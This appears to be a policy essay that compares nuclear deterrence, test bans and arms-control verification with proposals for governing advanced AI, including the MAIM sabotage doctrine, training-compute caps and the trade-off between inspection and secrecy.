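Warning systems have also reported attacks that were not happening. In November 1979 American screens showed a large Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. In June 1980 a faulty chip produced similar warnings. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite registered sunlight on high clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles.

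Leaders can misjudge a crisis even when the equipment works. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials considering an invasion did not know that the Soviets had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons on the island. American sailors also dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it.

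Defenders of deterrence reply that none of these incidents led to war. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars start because leaders choose them, not by accident. But for most of that history leaders had days to check a report, whereas a missile crosses between continents in about half an hour. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* gives a better answer: leaders whose forces can survive an attack do not have to fire as soon as they receive a warning. The false alarms are fairly good evidence for this, and also evidence against relying on silo-based missiles that a leader might feel obliged to launch within minutes.

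The absence of nuclear war since the first Soviet test in 1949 is limited evidence that deterrence is reliable. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the next 77 years would have been about 46% (0.99 to the power of 77). At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 93%. The record is consistent with both, although one risk is ten times the other. It is stronger evidence against a risk of 5% a year, which would have left only a 2% chance of avoiding war. Even this inference is open to doubt, because few people might be left to study the record if deterrence had failed. Some scholars also attribute the absence of nuclear war partly to a moral taboo against using the weapons.

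### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it had sole control of it, and could destroy them if it lost control. Rivals would be in danger either way, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every government expects this, none will make an open bid for dominance.

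The sabotage would begin with covert interference in training runs and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres and, at the extreme, to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The plan recommends building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. It needs four things to work:

- Each country can see what its rivals' AI projects are doing.
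- They understand in advance which activities will provoke sabotage.
- The sabotage works, and can be repeated if the rival rebuilds.
- Afterwards the victim does not escalate, and the saboteur does not use the delay to make its own bid.

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to retaliate.

| | Nuclear retaliation | AI sabotage |
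|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An attack that has happened | Progress that may become dangerous |
| Cost of waiting | Small, if enough weapons can survive | The chance to stop the rival may pass |
| A few surviving targets | Enough to make the threat work | Possibly enough to make it fail |
| Result of a false alarm | Possibly a nuclear war | A lost training run, or a war if the victim escalates |

The third row follows from the silo example. If a rival has 100 suitable data centres and sabotage succeeds against them as often as the warheads did against silos, four will be left. Those four might let the rival finish its model, whereas the forty missiles that survived in the silo example would be a terrible threat to the attacker.

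The formula for striking first applies here too, with F as the damage from the conflict that sabotage might start and S as the damage from living under a rival with superintelligence. A leader who thinks S is ten times F will want to act on a 10% suspicion. Secure nuclear forces raise the level of suspicion at which an attack makes sense, whereas a belief that superintelligence means total domination lowers it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes the same point, arguing that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, which rested on neither side being able to disarm the other.

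Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, largely accept this description. They describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that critics are wrong to judge it by the conditions for retaliation, since sabotage slows a project whether or not the victim knows who did it. They also set a lower standard for MAIM than people set for nuclear deterrence, because it only has to last for some years, until countries can agree on something they can verify.

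### Seeing the project and drawing the line

Most of the criticism concerns the first two conditions. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments can count chips and data centres but will struggle to detect better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model, which had needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for an ordinary national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a dash to superintelligence.

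Spies could supply more information, but a spy who can report a laboratory's progress can probably steal its methods too. Hendrycks and his co-authors want countries to agree to inspections, and think the threat of sabotage would persuade them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to sabotage work it cannot see, and so cannot use that threat to obtain inspections. It might threaten other targets instead, but that would be ordinary coercion, and more dangerous.

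Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that anyone could enforce such a line, because a developer can approach it gradually. AI already speeds up AI research, and the human share of the work can keep shrinking without any single day on which an attack is clearly justified. MIRI adds that this line comes very late, when the rival may be close to a decisive advantage.

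Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly how large a cyberattack on its critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, and deliberate vagueness is harder when neither side can observe the threshold. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating the computing power that frontier training requires. Inspectors could see those more easily, though the world would have to give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

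### Whether sabotage would work, and what would follow

Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that AI projects are vulnerable today. The data centres are large, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But a developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved copy. MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly, but both kept going more slowly. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Mueller, doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

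Rehman and his colleagues also raise a problem that better weapons would not solve. A government that stops its project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. The LessWrong essay *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues similarly that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing course alone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres and might choose less alarming methods. If it refused every demand for openness, they add, other governments would know what it intended. These are real benefits, but they would only slow a race and provide information about it, which is less than the word "assured" suggests.

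The original analogy helps least with the condition that a state show restraint after its project is sabotaged. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Wildeford and Delaney think China might be deterred from sabotage. Most people also still regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, and argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war. Rival governments would have to agree on the new norms before the first attack, since a government that thinks its project is legitimate will treat sabotage as aggression.

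Hendrycks and Khoja's most persuasive reply is that many of these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree in part, listing preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing and suggesting that carefully designed deterrence might be one alternative to racing. But announcing a doctrine of sabotage could also encourage governments to prepare attacks they would not otherwise have considered. Mueller suggests that China, for example, might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them, which would leave it little reason to attack.

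### Would AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

The motive for sabotage depends on how much power superintelligence would give its owner. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks this very unlikely. To disarm a nuclear power, a country would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at almost the same time, and it could never rehearse the operation, which would have thousands of steps. If AI could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, they could move to large lakes inside their own countries. If it produced a perfect missile shield, an enemy could smuggle bombs in.

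Fearon uses North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, to show what nuclear weapons can do. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea's bombs now make an invasion far too dangerous, and a richer or better-armed America would face much the same risk. If Fearon is right, China could fall well behind in AI and still be safe from conquest, so it would have less reason to start a war over an American training run.

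He accepts that AI could affect the nuclear balance. A country that feared its missiles were vulnerable might build more of them or prepare them to launch faster. He considers panic in a crisis more likely than a planned first strike. Mueller adds that a government convinced its rival is about to neutralise its weapons may attack, even if the rival could never have done so.

Mazarr, by contrast, expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. He proposes that Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make their data centres and societies harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend emphasizing resilience, based on the developments that steadied the Cold War. For a government that fears attack, resilience is closer to what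 Wohlstetter advised for bombers, because a rival has less reason to sabotage a project that can survive it.

Mazarr's proposal to hide, disperse and defend data centres conflicts directly with MAIM, though. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and warn that governments may see heavy protection as an escalation. A data centre that survives an attack can go on training the model that the other side fears, whereas a surviving missile is useful mainly for retaliation. Protecting American data centres might therefore reassure Beijing if Beijing expects gradual AI progress, but alarm it if Beijing expects a sudden leap.

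## Test bans as limits on weapons development

Despite deterrence, the superpowers kept designing new weapons, and their designers wanted to test them. Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, over half of them American. Since the 1950s, governments have tried to slow weapons development by banning some or all tests. Proposals to limit the computing power used to train AI would similarly restrict one conspicuous step in development.

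### Why designers want to test

A country can build a simple bomb without testing it. The United States had never tested the type of uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, and South Africa built its weapons without a confirmed test. Lighter or more efficient weapons leave less margin for error, and only an explosion shows for certain that the calculations were right. Designers also test to find out whether a warhead could go off in a crash or a fire.

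*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, counts 1,054 American tests, 715 Soviet tests and 45 Chinese tests, which China measured with poorer instruments. Chinese designers therefore have much less data for checking their computer models. A test ban preserves this American advantage, but it does not limit how many weapons a country builds. China has expanded its arsenal from about 300 warheads to 600 in recent years without an acknowledged test.

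### The moratorium and the treaty of 1963

In the summer of 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and concluded that 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land could identify most explosions of five kilotons (the energy of 5,000 tons of TNT) or more. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn while their diplomats negotiated a treaty. New American data soon showed that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less, an effect called decoupling.

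The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and within two months had exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The United States resumed two weeks later. Soviet laboratories had evidently used part of the nearly three-year moratorium to prepare. Los Alamos had also carried on with secret experiments that released a trivial amount of nuclear energy, mostly to check that warheads were safe in accidents.

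The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It was a response to public protest against radioactive fallout, and it succeeded as a public health measure but did little to slow the superpowers' weapons development. Hall (2026) points out in *30 years later* that the treaty still allowed underground tests, which the nuclear powers used to keep developing new weapons. About two-thirds of all American tests came after the treaty. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

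### Three inspections or seven

The negotiators had wanted a complete ban. Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes. It had first asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and by early 1963 was asking for seven. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three, believing an American negotiator had already said that number would be acceptable. The negotiator denied saying so. Soviet officials regarded inspectors as likely spies, and Khrushchev would not go higher.

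A simple calculation illustrates the dispute between the two sides. Suppose that seismologists could not explain 50 tremors a year, that five of these were secret tests, and that inspectors chose among the 50 sites at random. Seven inspections would have a 55% chance of finding at least one test, and three would have a 28% chance. Inspectors who went to the most suspicious sites would do better. Governments cannot use seismology to decide whether a 55% chance is enough.

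The political scientist Nancy Gallagher examined the test-ban talks in her dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), and in a later book that continues the story to the Clinton administration. Her central argument, as Daley (2026) summarises it in *Proving the Negative*, is that instruments have measurable limits, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable, and so what counts as "adequate" verification. Opponents of a ban could assume that decoupling was easy and treat any chance of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters could reply that a cheat would have to dig an enormous cavity, hide the digging and contain the radioactivity. Gallagher finds that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement on serious limits.

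American researchers had found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than they expected, which justified part of the fall from 20 inspections. But nobody had a measurement that justified seven inspections rather than three, and the disagreement helped to leave underground testing legal for another 33 years.

### Measuring a test from far away

An underground explosion pushes outward in every direction, so it produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce more shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Seismologists compare the two to judge what happened. They then estimate the size of an explosion from its magnitude, using the formula

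m = a + b log Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the rock and the path the waves take. For the main Soviet test site, in the hard rock of Kazakhstan, common values are a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a 150-kiloton test there would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.1.

The yield in this example, 150 kilotons, is the limit that the United States and the Soviet Union set for underground tests in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. The limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so most design work could continue, and designers could test larger weapons at reduced yield. Compliance was also hard to verify. Seismic waves lose more energy under Nevada than under the Soviet test site, and typical values for Nevada are a = 3.92 and b = 0.81. An analyst who used those values for the Soviet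 test would estimate its yield at about 460 kilotons, three times the limit. American officials corrected for the difference, but for years the correction was too small.

Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that the treaty was still stalled in the Senate in the 1980s amid arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988 each country let the other measure a nuclear test at its own test site. They agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. By then, according to SWP, each had carried out about 300 more underground tests.

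### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists from many countries had meanwhile begun to prepare for a complete ban, though governments had not yet agreed to one. Sweden proposed the Group of Scientific Experts at the Geneva disarmament conference in 1976. Its members worked out how national stations could record tremors in the same way, what data they should send and how international centres should combine it. Governments told the group not to judge whether such a network would be adequate to verify a treaty. This kept Gallagher's political question out of the group's work, so Soviet and American scientists could cooperate while their governments disagreed.

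The group then tested its methods. In 1984 stations in more than 30 countries exchanged short summaries of their recordings over the telecommunications network of the world's weather services. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings. A third trial began in January 1995 and became the prototype for the monitoring system of the 1996 treaty. Daley takes this as evidence that countries can test methods together before they reach a political agreement, but notes that it took two decades.

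### The ban of 1996 and the work it left legal

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, however small. After the Geneva conference failed to reach consensus, the UN General Assembly adopted the text in September 1996. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It is still not in force, because all 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear technology must ratify it first. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999.

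Most countries have still obeyed the ban. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but the five older nuclear powers have not acknowledged a test since 1996.

Weapons designers turned to laboratory experiments and computer simulations. The treaty allows subcritical experiments, which use plutonium or uranium but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. SWP reports that the United States has carried out 34 since 1992 and wants to reach three a year by the end of the decade. The United States feeds the results into simulations, along with data from powerful lasers and X-ray machines, at a cost of $10 billion to $16 billion a year. SWP argues that an explosion mainly shows that a weapon works, while the newer methods show how and why. But the simulations depend on data from old explosions, so they are more reliable for existing warheads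 than for a substantially new design. They also help the United States more than China, which has data from fewer explosions.

### The network and North Korea

The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, has built most of its monitoring system even though the treaty has not entered into force. The CTBTO (2026) reported that 307 of 337 planned facilities had been certified by February 2026. They detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. North Korea's nuclear tests were the system's first real trials.

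| Test | Magnitude | Stations that detected it | Radioactive gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | Xenon in Canada two weeks later |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 | None |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 96 | Xenon about 55 days later |

The number of stations that detected each test rose partly because the network was growing and partly because the bombs were bigger. In 2013 member states had the data before North Korea announced the test, according to the CTBTO. In 2006 the network located the explosion to within an area of 880 square kilometres, according to the Arms Control Association. That is slightly less than the 1,000 square kilometres that the treaty would allow inspectors to search.

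Seismic waves alone cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. By one estimate, North Korea contained more than 99.9% of the radioactivity from its 2009 test. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* could not rule out a hoax with conventional explosives, though a hoax would have taken a thousand tons or more. The CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* explains that the treaty leaves member states, rather than the organisation, to decide whether an explosion was nuclear.

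North Korea's largest test, in September 2017, also shows how rough the yield estimates are. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* reports that the organisation first gave the magnitude as 5.8 and then revised it to 6.1. With the values for Kazakhstan, the revision raises the estimated yield from about 63 kilotons to about 158. Published estimates range from roughly 100 kilotons to 250 or more.

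### Accusations against China and Russia

No country has openly tested a nuclear weapon since then, but the moratorium is in more danger than at any time since the 1990s. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon played this down, and the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion by December 2026.

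On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations under the test ban treaty. The Colorado broadcaster KRDO reported that DiNanno also repeated an earlier American finding that Russia had carried out small tests involving a self-sustaining chain reaction. Both countries deny testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). China calls the charge against it a pretext for American tests.

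There is little public evidence about the Chinese event. The monitoring system recorded two tiny tremors 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO says that it can reliably identify only explosions of about 500 tons or more, and that it cannot tell what caused the tremors. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and would neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test that day.

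SWP takes the accusation more seriously. It starts from the American estimate of 10 tons, which is about what the formula gives for a magnitude of 2.75 (the Kazakhstan values give roughly 5 tons). Decoupling in hard rock could weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, so the real yield might have been 200 to 400 tons, too much for a permitted experiment. SWP suggests that the second tremor was the cavity collapsing. This argument is partly circular, because the high yield follows only if there was a decoupled explosion. The coordinates that the CTBTO published for the two tremors are also nearly 60 kilometres apart, which does not fit a collapse, although coordinates for tremors this small may well be badly wrong.

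Inspectors could look for better evidence on site, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in October and November 2026, using 150 tonnes of equipment. The United States has also blown up conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled tests, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) recommends that countries voluntarily open their test sites, which would be a more direct remedy. China and Russia declined the Biden administration's invitation to visit Nevada, but Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reports that the Trump administration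 is now pressing China for reciprocal visits.

According to the official timetable that SWP cites, the United States could carry out a basic nuclear test in six to ten months, but a fully instrumented one would take two to three years. The United States would probably lose by testing, since experts in Losey (2025), *Experts*, expect other countries to follow and use their own tests to catch up.

### Caps on training compute

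*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Laws in the European Union and California already use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but they do not cap it.

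The limit is much stricter than the 1974 one, which allowed most of the work already under way. Grok 4's training run used about 5×10^26 FLOP, some 500 times the proposed cap. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At 40% of the peak speed used earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Anyone trying to cheat would therefore need many more chips, which are easier to notice.

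A compute cap would in one way do more than a test ban, because a training run produces the model itself, whereas a weapon test gives designers information about a bomb they can build anyway. For the same reason, inspectors would have to work faster. Waiting 55 days to detect xenon from a North Korean nuclear test did little harm, but a developer can copy a finished model within hours, so Daley wants monitoring to work during the training run.

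Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, though, and better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models falls roughly threefold a year. If that continued, a developer could match Grok 4 with a legal training run in less than six years. Scher and colleagues expect this problem, so their draft also restricts research on AI algorithms and lets the parties change the thresholds. But better algorithms are hard to detect, as Jason Ross Arnold argued in his criticism of MAIM. If the research restrictions failed, Washington and Beijing would have to keep agreeing to lower the cap.

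Developers can also use more computation when running a model, for example by having it reason for longer or by keeping the best of many attempts at a problem. Daley points out that this can add abilities without a new training run. It is the nearest AI equivalent of the move from test sites to simulation, and probably a bigger loophole, because the extra computation directly improves the model's results, while designers only learn more about a weapon from a simulated explosion. Inspectors could try to limit this use too, but it would be difficult to distinguish from training. In reinforcement learning, where a developer rewards a model for good answers, the chips are generating answers much of the time, just as they do for customers.

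The test-ban negotiators eventually avoided arguments about thresholds by setting the limit at zero. Negotiators of an AI agreement cannot do this without banning the small models that ordinary businesses train, so they would have to agree on how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. Daley suggests that laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists test monitoring methods in much shorter cycles than the seismologists used. These tests could measure how often a method misses a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Governments would still have to decide what miss rate to accept, and opponents of the agreement could always demand a lower one.

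## Limits on arsenals and inspection between rivals

The test-ban talks of 1963 stalled partly because Khrushchev would not accept more than three inspections a year. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on the weapons themselves in 1969, they avoided this dispute by limiting only what they could count by satellite. They signed their first agreements in 1972, but did not agree to inspections of each other's missile bases until 1987.

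| Agreement | Main limit for each side | How the parties checked | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Missile silos and submarine launch tubes, frozen near existing numbers | Satellites and other national technical means | Warheads per missile, bombers, stored missiles |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 200 missile interceptors at two sites, cut in 1974 to 100 at one site | National technical means | Research, and defences against shorter-range missiles |
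| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means, plus inspections until 2001 | Missiles on ships and aircraft, and the warheads from scrapped missiles |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | National technical means, flight-test data and 12 kinds of inspection | Many weapons on bombers, stored warheads, short-range weapons |
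| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | National technical means, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year | The same three categories as START I |

### Counting silos from space

A missile silo takes a long time to build and cannot move, so satellite photographs gave each side a good count of the other's silos. In the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. They took complaints to a joint commission that met in private.

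A photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. By the late 1970s it had 550 Minuteman missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each. These counted as 1,046 launchers under SALT I but carried about 6,600 warheads. The Soviet Union followed from the mid-1970s with larger missiles, some of which carried ten. SALT I did not limit this change, which did the most to undermine stability because multiple warheads make it more tempting to strike first.

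Satellites were only part of the reason. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on multiple warheads that required on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed a ban that allowed testing, so that it could catch up. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations for President Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with such weapons. The SALT II treaty of 1979 partly solved the verification problem by counting every missile of a given type as having multiple warheads if the country had ever tested that type with them. Flight tests are easy to observe, so neither country had to look inside the other's missiles to apply the rule. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both countries broadly kept to it until 1986.

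The ABM Treaty was easier to check because missile defence needs enormous radars. In 1983, an American satellite photographed one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

### Inspectors at bases and factories

Under the INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, because the first stage of a permitted missile made there looked much like that of a banned one. They could X-ray missile canisters leaving the factory. The United States had first demanded the right to inspect anywhere at any time. When Gorbachev seemed ready to agree, American officials dropped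 the demand because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in the United States.

START I (the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, and inspectors checked that individual missiles carried no more. Each side also gave the other the measurements its missiles broadcast during test flights. The rule for bombers was much looser. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry more than a dozen bombs.

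For missiles, New START replaced the assigned numbers with the number of warheads each one actually carried. At the start of a visit, the base's staff told inspectors the number on each missile. The inspectors then picked one missile to check. The staff removed its nose cone and covered the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.

Up to ten of the 18 annual inspections could take place at bases with deployed weapons. If a country had put extra warheads on 5% of its missiles, inspectors who checked ten randomly chosen missiles a year would have a 40% chance of finding at least one violation in a year and a 92% chance in five years. If 10% of the missiles had extra warheads, the one-year chance would be 65%. Random checks suit an arsenal of hundreds of missiles because the violations they are likely to miss are small and matter least.

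*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how much access inspectors had and whether the other side could refuse them. START I came first with 58.7, followed by New START with 56.8 and the INF Treaty with 53.7. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8, though the weapons it bans could kill millions. The researchers attribute the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow had similar reasons to demand strict checks and similar power to insist on them. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose. They also measure what a treaty provides for rather than how it is carried out, so New START's score does not reflect the years in which no inspections took place.

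### Why the stockpiles fell

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the 1986 peak, roughly 40,000 of them Soviet. The January 2026 figure of 12,187 is about 83% lower. But no treaty in the table required anyone to dismantle a warhead, so it is easy to give the treaties too much credit for the decline.

According to US government figures, the American stockpile fell from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to about 23,000 in the mid-1980s, before any treaty had reduced it. It then halved from 22,217 in 1989 to 10,979 in September 1994, three months before START I entered into force. Much of that cut came from promises to withdraw most short-range weapons, which George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev made separately in the autumn of 1991, without a treaty or inspections. The stockpile halved again between 2003 and 2009, when the only new treaty on strategic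 weapons had no verification rules of its own and did not cover stored warheads.

The end of the Cold War therefore explains most of the drop from 70,000 to 12,000. The treaties contributed less, but they still helped. Bush and Gorbachev made their promises two months after signing START I, when inspectors were already working in both countries under the INF Treaty. START I also set a schedule for cutting missiles and bombers, which Russia kept to through the turmoil of the 1990s.

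### How the treaties ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states". The day after the withdrawal, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never entered into force. START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles and so corrected the main omission of SALT I.

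In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, the 9M729. By the American account, Russia tested it to a long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and to a shorter range from a mobile one. Together the tests showed that Russia had a banned weapon. INF inspections had ended in 2001, but American intelligence detected the violation. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in August 2019 after failing for years to get Russia to stop. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

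New START inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two presidents had used in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year, but no formal agreement followed. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving no binding limit on the two largest arsenals. Both countries could add stored warheads to existing missiles faster than they could build new ones.

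### What inspection gives away

Daley begins his warnings about AI agreements with the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control is so rare when arms races are so expensive. They answer that a country has to show its rival enough to prove it is complying, but the rival can use the same access to learn where to attack. They find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

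The trade-off can be written as a simple condition. Let c be the least access that would convince the rival of compliance, and s the most that a country can allow before the access endangers it. An agreement is possible only if

c ≤ s

Limits on missile silos required little intrusive inspection because satellites did most of the monitoring. Each side could also safely allow a fair amount of inspection, because the other already knew where its silos were and it could rely on submarines that no inspector could follow. Biological weapons are at the other extreme. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or anthrax, so inspectors need to see a great deal, and much of what they see will be legitimate commercial secrets.

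Daley puts AI data centres between the two. They are large and easy to find, but one cluster of chips may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces. He examines a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint technical body monitor it. The body would compare records from the chips with an inventory and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would set no caps, but it would give each country warning of what the other was doing. Both might want this if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, but a country that did expect it would have no reason to warn its rival.

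Daley argues that better monitoring can make such an agreement harder, because software that is better at spotting an undeclared run is also better at extracting secrets from harmless records. Simple reports on chip use, collected over time, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

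Suppose c is 40 and s is 50 on a common scale, so a deal is possible. Better analysis lowers c to 30, since the monitors need less data. If it also makes the data more revealing, s might fall to 25, and a deal is no longer possible. Daley expects a cycle in which countries respond by sharing less, opponents at home call the remaining checks inadequate, and negotiators have to ask for more access.

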